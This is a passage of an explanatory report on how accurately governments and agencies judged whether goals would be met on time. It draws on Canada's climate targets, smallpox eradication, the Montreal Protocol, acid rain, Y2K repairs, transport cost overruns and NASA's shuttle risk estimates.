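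### Canada's missed targets

The pandemic did not rescue Canada. Its environment commissioner, an auditor who reports to Parliament, reviewed three decades of climate promises in 2021.

| Promise | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Return emissions to their 1990 level | 2000 | Missed |
| Cut emissions to 6% below 1990 | 2008–2012 | Missed, after Canada left the Kyoto Protocol |
| Cut emissions to 17% below 2005 | 2020 | Missed, with a cut of about 9% |

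The commissioner found that emissions had risen by more than a fifth since 1990, and that no other country in the G7 group of rich democracies had done worse since the Paris Agreement. Governments had repeatedly made plans and carried out too little of each. An adviser to the prime minister who signed the Kyoto Protocol later said that ministers had known they might well miss its target.

In 2012 Canada's environment minister announced that the country was halfway to meeting its 2020 target, which was to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level. Officials had measured progress against a projection of how high emissions would have risen without any policies. Compared with 2005, they expected emissions to fall by only a few per cent by 2020. They had also begun to count the carbon that forests absorb, which improved the projection for 2020. In 2014 the commissioner concluded that growth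 in emissions would not be reversed in time and that Canada would miss the target, which it did.

A government's claim that it is on track to meet a target means little while it can still choose how to measure success. The UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) reviewed progress towards the 2020 targets in *Assessing Progress by Developed Country Parties Towards their Emission Reduction Targets* (2017). Three years before the deadline, Canada still had no agreed way to include emissions from land, including forests, in its total.

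The problem continued with the next target, a cut of 40% to 45% by 2030. In 2024 the commissioner found that recent improvements in the 2030 projection came from revised data and methods, not from anything governments had done.

### Luck, accounting and policy

Other countries also chose their own rules, but Canada chose unusually late. Rich countries could meet their 2020 targets by cutting emissions at home, buying credits for cuts made elsewhere, or counting changes in forests and farmland. The UNFCCC found that there were no agreed rules under the main climate treaty for counting changes in forests and farmland. It also found that most countries could not say how much many of their policies were reducing emissions. In such cases, a government may know that its emissions have fallen without knowing whether its policies caused the fall.

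The official verdicts with known or nearly known results come out as follows.

| Target | Official verdict | Result | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2013–2017 | Likely to be met (2015) | Met | Financial crisis and accounting, more than policy |
| UK, 2018–2022 | Likely to be met (2015) | Met | Cleaner electricity, helped by the pandemic |
| UK, 2023–2027 | Shortfall under current policies (2015) | Well on track in 2026 | Later policies, with help from outside events |
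| EU, 2020 | On track (2014) | Met early | An easy target, weak growth and policy |
| Germany, 2020 | Would be missed (2018 and 2019) | Met | Pandemic |
| Canada, 2020 | Would be missed (2014) | Missed | Too little policy |

All three on-track verdicts were right, but at least two were about easy targets. When the European Environment Agency judged the EU to be on track in 2014, emissions were already about 19% below their 1990 level, and the target was a 20% cut. Britain met its second carbon budget with 384 million tonnes to spare, so even a fairly large error would not have changed the result. These successes give little reason to trust an on-track verdict for a target that requires much faster cuts than before.

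Judgments that a country would miss its target were less accurate, mostly for reasons that don't reflect poor forecasting. Germany was expected to miss its target but met it because of the pandemic, and in Britain later governments acted to close the gap. Canada's commissioner was right partly because the government didn't act on the warning.

These results are also less independent than they look, because the pandemic cut emissions almost everywhere in 2020, when many climate targets fell due. Developed countries as a group met their shared goal of a 20% cut from 1990 levels that year, but the Indian think tank CEEW attributes a substantial part of the cut to the pandemic. This one event could therefore have made forecasts of success correct in many countries. Comparing emissions in 2019 and 2021 with the target level is a fairer test than using 2020 alone, and Germany's emissions exceeded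 its target level in both years.

### The EU's target for 2030

In November 2026 the European Environment Agency judged that the EU was still on track to meet its 2030 climate targets, chiefly a 55% net cut in emissions from 1990 levels. *EU on track for 2030 emissions targets, but progress must accelerate* (Wright, 2026) reported that emissions fell by 1.6% in 2025, according to early figures, and that net cuts had slowed. The EU can be on track while cutting too slowly only if the projection depends on faster cuts later, and the agency stressed that governments must fully implement their EU and national measures.

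This verdict, like the agency's earlier ones, rests on projections by national governments. Those projections have improved since 2005, and in the 2010 comparison they usually overestimated emissions. But that comparison covered only projections with existing measures, and a recession had reduced emissions. A projection that depends on planned measures could still contain the error that the British court found, which was to assume that every policy would deliver in full.

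## When were safety goals met on time, and did anyone foresee it?

Governments missed many of the goals in the earlier sections, and luck helped them meet some of the others, such as Germany's 2020 climate target. This section adds four famous successes: the eradication of smallpox, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, the American cuts in acid rain, and the repair of computers before the year 2000. People remember these cases because they went well, so they aren't evidence of how often safety goals are met, but they can show whether officials expected success and what these programmes had that others lacked.

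### Smallpox

The severe form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, told WHO's assembly that the world could eradicate the disease within ten years. WHO began a programme the next year but left most of the work to the affected countries, according to EBSCO's *World Health Organization Intensifies Its Campaign to Eradicate Smallpox*. Each country was supposed to vaccinate at least 80% of its target population. Smallpox was endemic in 59 countries and territories in 1958 and in 31 in 1966.

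That year WHO's director-general proposed a stronger ten-year programme, which would cost the organisation $2.4 million a year. Many governments doubted that eradication was possible, and others did not want to pay more. The assembly debated the plan for three days and passed it by two votes.

The new programme began in January 1967. Health workers still vaccinated whole populations, but they also had to report cases every week, and special teams contained each outbreak by vaccinating the people around it. By 1973 the number of endemic countries had fallen from 30 to five, according to Shafa's report for WHO, *Present State of Global Smallpox Eradication* (1973). The aim was to stop the disease within the next two smallpox seasons, by about the middle of 1975. Bangladesh had Asia's last case in October 1975, but the virus kept spreading in Ethiopia and later reached Somalia.

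The ten-year deadline passed in December 1976, when WHO knew of only two active cases. *Smallpox eradication*, published in 1977, judged that the goal "will virtually be achieved". Searchers then found an epidemic in Somalia, with more than 3,000 cases in 1977. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, a hospital cook named Ali Maow Maalin, fell ill that October. WHO missed its deadline by ten months, and the 1977 judgment was too optimistic about the work left. Polio officials have also underestimated the remaining work many times, but smallpox was easier to track, and the teams contained the Somali outbreak within a year.

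The smallpox programmes of 1959 and 1967 used essentially the same vaccine, but the later one had more money, a reliable supply of freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat, and people whose job was to look for cases. International commissions also searched formerly infected countries before WHO accepted that the disease was gone. Even so, the earlier programme had cleared smallpox from nearly half of the affected countries before the second one began.

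### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy it. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence of damage grew and companies developed substitutes, governments agreed instead to phase out CFCs completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones.

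Most countries complied, with exemptions for a few uses such as asthma inhalers. Russia and some other former Soviet states finished several years late. By November 2026, the world had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat (2026). The 1987 negotiators had therefore aimed much lower than what governments and companies could achieve.

Scientific panels also estimate when the ozone layer will recover, and these dates have shifted.

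| Assessment | Antarctic | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2050 | 2044 at mid-latitudes |
| 2006 | 2065 | 2049 at mid-latitudes |
| 2022 | About 2066 | 2045 in the Arctic, 2040 in the rest of the world |

The dates for 2002 and 2006 come from *Ozone hole* (2006), a press release from the UN's environment programme (UNEP). The panel had found that old refrigerators and other equipment held more CFCs than it had thought, and that the air over Antarctica would take longer to clear. It also expected companies to make more of a substitute that does some damage to ozone. The delay did not mean countries had broken their promises.

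The dates for 2022 come from the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. They refer to ozone returning to its 1980 level, while the dates for 2006 referred to chlorine, the main gas that destroys ozone. Some of the apparent improvement outside the Antarctic may therefore come from the change of measure.

The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. In November NOAA said that the ozone layer was still on track to recover "by later this century", although the 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. It attributed the size to unusual weather, and scientists estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. NOAA's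 forecast may well be right, but "later this century" would still be true if recovery came decades after 2066.

The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because officials expected this use to decline and only 0.5% of the chemicals to escape. Instead, the use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes, according to a study in *Nature Communications* summarised in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). If that continues, the ozone layer could recover six to eleven years later at mid-latitudes. Governments put off a decision on these chemicals at their November 2025 meeting (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

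Scientists can discover such problems because they measure the gases in the air and do not have to rely on what countries report. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimated the increase at about 13,000 tonnes a year. If these extra emissions came from ten years of making insulating foam, they would delay the end of the ozone hole by a few years, because the foam would keep leaking CFC-11. Continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would have delayed recovery by well over a decade. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

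Governments have since used the same treaty to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. Almost all of these governments met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). But scientists measure more HFC-23, one of these gases, in the air than countries' reports can explain. In November 2026, governments asked for more analysis of the gap but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

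### Acid rain and the cost of rules

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations makes rain acidic, which kills fish and damages forests. In 1990 the US Congress ordered power companies to cut their emissions to 8.95 million tons a year by 2010, about half the 1980 level. Companies needed a permit for each ton and could trade them. Monitors in the chimneys measured each plant's emissions, and a company that exceeded its permits paid an automatic fine. Nearly all companies complied, and total emissions fell below the cap in 2007, three years early. Many lakes and soils have recovered more slowly, because decades of acid rain washed out the minerals that neutralise acid.

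Officials expected the programme to work but overestimated its cost. Forecasts of the permit price ranged from a few hundred dollars to over $1,000 a ton, yet in 1996 permits sold for less than $100. Cheaper rail transport had allowed many plants to switch to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, and the equipment that removes sulphur from smoke had also become cheaper.

American regulators often made this kind of error. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official forecasts with later results for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated it for six.

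Many of these rules cost less than officials expected because they achieved less, so the overestimates don't necessarily show that officials were too pessimistic. Suppose officials expect a rule to remove 100,000 tons of pollution at $500 a ton, for a total of $50 million. If some companies ignore the rule and it removes only 60,000 tons, the total falls to $30 million. The officials overestimated the cost, but they also overestimated how much pollution the rule would remove. Harrington and colleagues attribute the errors in quantity to incomplete compliance and to the difficulty of knowing what companies would have emitted without the rule. They attribute overestimates of the cost per ton to unexpected innovation, especially under rules that used economic incentives, as the acid rain programme did.

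In later reviews, Resources for the Future, the institute that published the study, examined the benefits of 22 rules or parts of rules. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten by at least 25%, estimated six fairly accurately and underestimated six. The Cato Institute campaigns against regulation, but the count supports the point about quantities.

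Frequent overestimates do not prove bias either, because the size of the errors matters as well as their number. If each rule has a four-in-five chance of costing $80 million and a one-in-five chance of costing $180 million, the average cost is $100 million. An official who forecasts $100 million for each rule will overestimate the cost of four rules out of five, yet be right on average.

### The year 2000 problem

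Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. A system with this fault could miscalculate a pension or reject a valid bank card. The repair was tedious but well understood. Programmers had to find every date in the program, correct it and test the result.

From 1997 the White House budget office published quarterly reports on the 24 largest federal agencies' progress in repairing their computer systems. The reports sorted the agencies into three groups by whether they were making enough progress. The office told agencies to have their essential systems ready by March 1999, nine months before the real deadline at the end of 1999. They had repaired 92% of those systems by March, and the early deadline left them time to reach 99.9% by mid-December.

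The percentages rose partly because the list of systems shrank. Agencies counted well over 7,000 essential systems in 1998 but a little over 6,000 at the end of 1999, because they had retired or merged some and decided that others were not essential. If 5,000 systems were ready, shortening the list from 7,500 to 6,200 would raise the share from 67% to 81% without any further repairs. Congress's auditors also found that some agencies had reported systems as ready too soon.

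Stephen Horn, a California congressman who chaired a House subcommittee on government management, gave the agencies letter grades. He gave the government as a whole an F in June 1998, a D later that year, a C+ in February 1999 and a B+ that November. The grades relied largely on the agencies' own data, but Horn's staff also projected when each agency would finish at its current pace. Some early projections put completion years after 2000.

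Those projections were false alarms, though Horn meant them as warnings, and agency heads had to answer for their grades in public. The method also suited the task badly, because agencies worked on many systems at once and counted each only when it had passed its tests. The share of finished systems therefore stayed low for a long time and then rose quickly. Eradication campaigns, by contrast, tend to progress quickly at first and slowly near the end.

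Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon lost the pictures from some of its spy satellites for several hours. A more serious error came to light in May in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and given more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

People still disagree about whether the danger justified the effort. American companies and governments spent about $100 billion, including more than $8 billion on federal systems. Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, point out that countries such as Italy, and many schools and small firms, did much less and also had little trouble. Defenders reply that these late starters relied less on old, custom-built software and benefited from corrections international suppliers had already made. Engineers had also found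 many faults during testing that would have stopped important systems.

The sceptics have good evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary, particularly on small systems that staff could have repaired after they failed. But no country left all its banks, power companies and government computers unrepaired, so comparing countries can't show that doing nothing would have been safe. Either way, the budget office was right when it said in late 1999 that the essential systems were ready.

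### What the successes had in common

Any four successes will have something in common when compared afterwards, so a list of shared features is only a hypothesis. Five features seem promising: few people or organisations had to act, they knew how to do it, anyone could check whether they had finished, the date was firm, and outsiders checked the work.

| | Who had to act | Finished when | Known method at the start | Outside check |
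|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Dozens of governments | Nobody catches it | Vaccine | International commissions |
| Ozone | A few dozen CFC makers, and their customers | CFC production ends | Substitutes for some uses | Measurements of the air |
| Acid rain | 110 power plants in the first phase | Emissions are below the cap | Cleaner coal, or filters for the smoke | Monitors in chimneys |
| Year 2000 | 24 large agencies | Systems pass their tests | Correcting the dates | Congress and its auditors |

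A clear end point and outside checks are the only features that all four cases share without qualification. Eradicating smallpox required the cooperation of many governments, and many uses of CFCs had no substitute in 1987. Only the year 2000 problem had a deadline that nobody could move. WHO missed its deadline for smallpox, and governments moved the CFC deadlines earlier.

The features do help to distinguish these goals from some that failed. Nearly 200 governments shared the biodiversity targets of 2010, many of which had no clear end point. The HIV treatment target that governments met early in 2015 had both a clear end point and a known method. Three of the four successes in the table were also goals for actions, such as ending production or repairing software, rather than for outcomes such as the recovery of the ozone layer, which is still decades away.

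Polio shows that a vaccine and an outside monitor are not enough to meet a goal on time, but that campaign involves many countries and a virus that is hard to detect. The destruction of chemical weapons is stronger evidence, because it had all five features and still ran late. A treaty that took effect in 1997 required the handful of countries that admitted having such weapons to destroy them by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension. Officials knew how many tonnes they had and how to burn or neutralise them, and international inspectors watched the work. The United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock by 2012 and finished in July 2023. Russia, which had the largest stock, finished in 2017.

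The American delay came mostly from legal limits and local opposition, and had little to do with chemistry. Federal law barred the army from moving the weapons between states, so it had to build a plant at each of nine storage sites. People near the sites in Kentucky and Colorado opposed incinerators, and Congress told the army to find another method there. Those two plants began work only in the second half of the 2010s. A method that works is not enough if the people responsible cannot get permission to use it wherever they need it. Polio vaccinators have had the same problem in Kandahar.

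The treaty's deadline was also less firm than it looked, since its members let the United States and Russia continue after 2012 without a penalty. By contrast, an American power company that exceeded its permits had to pay at once, and no government could move the deadline for year-2000 computer repairs.

In 2006, six years before the extended deadline, American officials announced that the United States would miss it and would have destroyed only about two-thirds of its stock by then. The country did miss the deadline, but it had destroyed more of its stock by then than they predicted.

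## Why do institutions expect to succeed more often than they do?

American officials announced six years ahead that they would miss the chemical weapons deadline, and they turned out to be slightly too pessimistic. Polio officials have mostly been too optimistic, as was the head of UNAIDS in 2017. People who give false reassurance may be sincerely mistaken, or they may be under pressure to sound more hopeful than they are. These two problems need different remedies. Better data and methods can help an honest forecaster, but someone whose budget depends on good news can use the same methods to reach the figure a superior wants.

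### The planning fallacy

People often underestimate how long their own task will take even though they know similar tasks ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested it on Canadian students.

Researchers telephoned 37 students who were finishing a thesis and asked when they would hand it in. On average, the students expected to take another 33.9 days but took 55.5. These averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

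| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| School work planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| One-hour computer exercise | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The students seem to have believed their predictions. For the school work and personal tasks in the second and third rows, they put their chances of finishing on time at 70% to 74% on average. Students who knew the researchers would compare their predictions with the results were just as optimistic. But Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone reported in 2006 that the optimism disappeared when people predicted anonymously, so a wish to impress others may play some part.

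Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish their work. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about what might go wrong. Students could remember earlier delays when asked, but they tended to blame them on temporary causes. For example, an academic who blames visiting in-laws for not finishing a weekend's work will expect to finish everything on a weekend when the in-laws aren't visiting.

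Officials can reason in the same way. The polio campaign could blame a vaccine boycott in Nigeria in 2004, outbreaks in Syria and the Horn of Africa in 2013, and an election in Pakistan in 2024. Each explanation was reasonable, but a similar event has happened before almost every deadline.

Remembering the past did not help much by itself. In the experiment with the computer exercise, one group recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, but their predictions were still too optimistic. Another group also worked out when they would finish this time if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. On average, they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished on time. But their individual predictions were wrong by about two days on average, as in the other groups, because these steps had made some students too pessimistic, which balanced those who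 remained too optimistic. A ministry that adds a standard allowance for delay could likewise get its average right without knowing which of its goals will fail.

Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, objects that most experiments on optimism used students doing simple tasks. Such tasks are very different from a global health campaign, but there is some evidence from people with more responsibility. Finance chiefs of large American companies gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return over the next year, but the return fell outside the range 67% of the time. In an experiment, researchers made some people feel powerful, and those people underestimated how long a task would take by more than others did. If that also holds outside the laboratory, ministers and chief executives may be especially prone to the planning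 fallacy.

### How likely steps add up to an unlikely plan

People who focus on their own plan tend to ask whether each step will work. A plan can pass that test at every step and still probably fail. Suppose a government promises to replace all lead water pipes by 2035. It has to pass a law (90% likely to happen on time), find the money (85%), map the pipes (90%), train enough plumbers (80%), get permission from property owners (85%) and finish the digging on schedule (90%). If the steps are independent, the chance that all six succeed is

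0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.42

To have an 80% chance overall, the government would need about a 96% chance at each step.

The steps in a real plan are rarely independent. A popular government might find all six easier, and the chance of success could then be as high as 80%, the figure for the weakest step. If the steps tended to fail in different circumstances, the chance could be as low as 20%. An official who calls the plan "likely" because every step is likely has not worked out which of these cases applies.

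Delays add up in a similar way, because a step can run many months late but can't finish many months early. If each of the six steps usually takes two months but takes seven months one time in five, a plan based on the usual times lasts 12 months. The work takes 18 months on average, and the chance of finishing on time is 26%.

Forecasts that assume nothing serious will go wrong are common enough that the World Bank named them the "everything goes according to plan" principle. The company that built the Channel Tunnel told investors in 1987 that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast. British ministers made the same assumption when they expected every climate policy to deliver in full.

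### Forecasts for railways, tunnels and roads

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately giving a more optimistic forecast than one believes, to win approval, money or votes. The best-known evidence comes from the costs of large public projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates available when decision makers chose to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%. On average, railways cost 45% more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34% and roads 20%. The estimates had not improved in 70 years.

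Flyvbjerg and two colleagues concluded that promoters underestimate costs on purpose, because projects that look cheap win approval. They argued that bad luck or poor methods would lead forecasters to overestimate about as often as they underestimate, and that naturally optimistic forecasters would have learned from 70 years of overruns.

They also relied on interviews by Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, in which planners, engineers and economists said they had "cooked" forecasts for public transport projects to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered the cost forecast and raised the passenger forecast to please a local politician. A consultant later told Flyvbjerg about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

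These admissions are the most direct evidence of deception, but they come from too few cases to show much about how common it is. Flyvbjerg and colleagues themselves wrote that they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo challenged the argument about learning in 2003 because they doubted that experts reliably learn from their own or other people's mistakes. The student experiments support their doubt, since people who treat every past delay as an exception have little to learn from it.

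Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that overruns can appear even if the forecasts are unbiased. Suppose three towns each propose a tunnel that would really cost €100 million. Their engineers make random errors and estimate €80 million, €100 million and €120 million, so the average is right. The government picks the cheapest proposal, and the tunnel overruns by 25%. This happens without anyone lying or being optimistic, because the government chose the project whose engineers had underestimated the cost the most.

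Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the same process with 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's national plan, and found that errors of a plausible size could produce large overruns. The more projects the government rejected, the larger the average overrun. They accept that deception also happens, but argue that a lopsided set of results doesn't prove it.

This effect can explain why governments adopt goals that turn out to be harder than they looked. It explains less well why there are repeated optimistic judgments about a goal they have already adopted. After the polio campaign missed its first few deadlines, for example, its officials had plenty of new evidence to correct the original estimate.

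The size of a cost overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured from. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 Swedish projects and found that estimates rose by 28% on average between the early and late planning stages, but by only 7% between the final go-ahead and completion. Most projects changed little and a few became far more expensive. Eliasson, who is affiliated with the agency that plans these projects, mainly blames early commitment. Sweden's government hardly ever drops a project once it is in the national plan, so in practice it decides before anyone knows the cost.

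The engineering researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui are the sharpest critics of the view that delusion and deception are the main causes of cost overruns. They say "no evidence at all" supports it, according to TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018) replied to an earlier paper by the two with *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, which criticised studies that mix different starting estimates or leave out extreme cases. Leaving out extreme cases matters if, as in Sweden, a few projects account for most of the cost increase.

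Flyvbjerg has softened his position after long discussions with Kahneman. They agreed that both honest optimism and political pressure distort forecasts, and that pressure matters more as the stakes rise. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though it doesn't tell us how much each contributes to any particular error.

### Telling error from pressure

The size of an error says little about its cause. Comparing forecasts made under different conditions is more informative.

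| What to compare | If the error is honest | If pressure causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Private and public forecasts | Equally optimistic | Public ones are more optimistic |
| Forecasts with more and less money at stake | Equally optimistic | More optimistic when more is at stake |
| Forecasts before and after someone starts to penalise errors | Little change | More realistic afterwards |

Private forecasts are the best evidence, but outsiders usually see them only after a court case or an inquiry. The other comparisons are harder to interpret. American states receive most of their road money by formula, whereas railways more often compete for approval. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that this might be why roads overran less, but railways are also more complicated to build. Similarly, penalties can improve forecasts by making honest forecasters think harder as well as by making dishonest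 ones more truthful.

Forecasters' own explanations are also limited evidence. Forecasters who were asked why their forecasts had been wrong did not name optimism as a main cause, but *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) points out that people may not notice their own optimism. According to Flyvbjerg, the forecasters did mention strategic misrepresentation. That answer is harder to dismiss because it reflects badly on their profession.

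### Promising more than anyone expects

A promise can also be too optimistic without deceiving anyone. Von Furstenberg (2008), in *Performance Measurement under Rational International Overpromising Regimes*, argues that governments regularly promise somewhat more in international agreements than anyone expects them to deliver. The habit survives because overpromising can, up to a point, help governments win votes, and other governments know roughly how much to discount the promises.

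If so, comparing a country's results with its promise is a poor test of its performance. Von Furstenberg proposes estimating statistically how much countries with given characteristics tend to overpromise, adjusting each target by that amount, and judging the result against the adjusted target. Suppose two countries each promise to cut emissions by 10%. Countries like the first usually fall eight percentage points short, and countries like the second two points short, so the adjusted targets are 2% and 8%. If the first country then cuts emissions by 4% and the second by 6%, the second has come closer to its promise, but only the first has met its adjusted target.

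Von Furstenberg applied this to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which industrialised countries promised to limit their emissions from 2008 to 2012. AirClim's *Most rich Kyoto countries off track* shows how widely the countries' results differed by 2006. Emissions in most former communist countries had fallen by 30% to 50% since 1990, for reasons that had little to do with climate policy. The EU had cut its emissions by 2.2%. In the other rich countries, excluding the United States, emissions had risen by 13.8%, and in Australia, Canada and New Zealand by more than 20%. Yet the countries as a group were very likely to comply, provided the former communist countries sold their surplus permits. The gap between a country's result and its target was therefore a poor measure of how hard its government had tried.

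The adjustment gives countries credit for beating low expectations that they created themselves, and governments may promise even more if they learn that others discount their promises. The treaty also set targets for fewer than forty countries, and the period those targets covered had only just begun in 2008, so any estimate of these countries' habits was rough.

In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) present a theoretical model in which leaders who want to be re-elected agree to environmental treaties that are more ambitious than they would otherwise choose, but too weak to ensure that anyone carries them out. Elections similarly make good news valuable to a government forecasting its own budget.

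Diplomats may know to discount a promise like "We will cut emissions by 10%" when it is an opening bid in a negotiation. The promise becomes a problem when an official repeats it as a forecast, because people who don't know the convention will plan around it. A town deciding how high to build its sea wall, for example, may not know to discount it.

### How pressure reaches a verdict

Officials can influence a verdict long before anyone calculates it, so they seldom need to invent a number. Lester and Neuhoff (2009), in *Understanding the Role of Policy Targets in National and International Governance*, describe the negotiation of measures as inherently political. They add that managing by targets works only if people don't manipulate the system, which people often do. The choice of indicator can determine the result, as it did when Canada's environment minister announced that the country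 was halfway to its 2020 climate target.

Governments may also negotiate the wording. They approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, and in 2014 they removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income. The graphs stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. An assessor who needs many governments' consent has a reason to choose a phrase that no government will dispute, such as "achievable with further effort".

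Moving the date is simpler still. A project that is two years behind can become "on track" overnight without anyone doing any more work.

Fundraising encourages optimistic estimates even when everyone is honest. Donors who compare campaigns by cost and finishing date will tend to choose those whose planners underestimated both. Flyvbjerg calls this the "survival of the unfittest", because the projects that look best on paper are often the ones with the largest errors. Once a donor has paid for most of a campaign, its managers can ask for more money to avoid wasting what has already been spent.

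Managers may also understate bad news as they report it upward. If a project is a year late and each of four layers of managers cuts the delay by a fifth before passing it on, the minister hears of a delay of about five months. Each manager may have had an honest reason for the cut, such as a plan to catch up. The minister may then sincerely repeat the five-month figure, which makes it hard to say whether the final judgment is an error or a misrepresentation.

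### The odds of losing a space shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

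Feynman also asked a manager and three engineers to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers answered about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that nobody could put a number on it but, when pressed, gave 1 in 100,000.

A base rate was available from earlier rocket flights. The launch site's safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that with great care NASA might do slightly better than 1 in 100. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

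The shuttle's record before the accident could not show whether the managers or the engineers were right about the risk. All 24 earlier flights had returned, and there was a 79% chance of that even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated. But some of those flights had returned with damaged seals, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable because nothing worse had followed.

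The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C). NASA managers objected, and the company's managers then withdrew the recommendation. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard of the dispute.

Feynman thought the managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep money coming from Congress, or might have sincerely believed their figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan leaned towards sincerity, arguing that managers followed the agency's rules and had gradually come to see the damaged seals as normal. Pressure to make public forecasts more optimistic than private ones could explain the gap between managers and engineers,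 but the same gap would appear if bad news never reached the managers. Either way, someone relying on NASA would have done better to ask the engineers.

### Reasons to sound alarmed

Institutions can also gain from bad news. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies and armed services estimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own bombers and missiles, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, gave the lowest. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The services had seen much of the same evidence, so the match between their estimates and their interests suggests that pressure affected at least some of the estimates.

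Other cases are less clear. In 2007 UNAIDS cut its estimate of the number of people with HIV from almost 40 million to about 33 million. James Chin, an epidemiologist who had worked for WHO, had accused UNAIDS of exaggerating the epidemic to hold public attention. UNAIDS attributed the cut to better data, especially from India. The earlier figures relied heavily on tests of pregnant women at clinics, many of them in cities, where HIV was more common, so even an honest statistician could have overestimated the epidemic.

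People who expect to be held to a forecast also have a reason to be cautious. In the 1960s NASA's engineers estimated that the Apollo moon programme would cost $10 billion. Their superiors told them they had assumed everything would work, and they raised the estimate to $13 billion. NASA's leaders then asked Congress for $20 billion. Flyvbjerg credits this margin with keeping Apollo on budget, though NASA's total in 1973 was about $25 billion before adjusting for inflation. An agency that adds such a margin may look too pessimistic if it finishes early or under budget, but it gives people a safer figure to plan with.

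Regulators and watchdogs can expect more blame for a disaster they failed to foresee than for a warning that proved unnecessary. This makes false alarms more likely, which is a reason to check their record as carefully as anyone else's.

An agency that runs a programme against a disease may overstate both how bad the disease is and how soon the programme will defeat it. A large danger justifies the agency's budget, and steady progress shows donors that it spends the money well. Its most credible statements are those that go against its interests, such as WHO's 2005 apology for missing its HIV treatment target.

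## Do independent assessors judge better?

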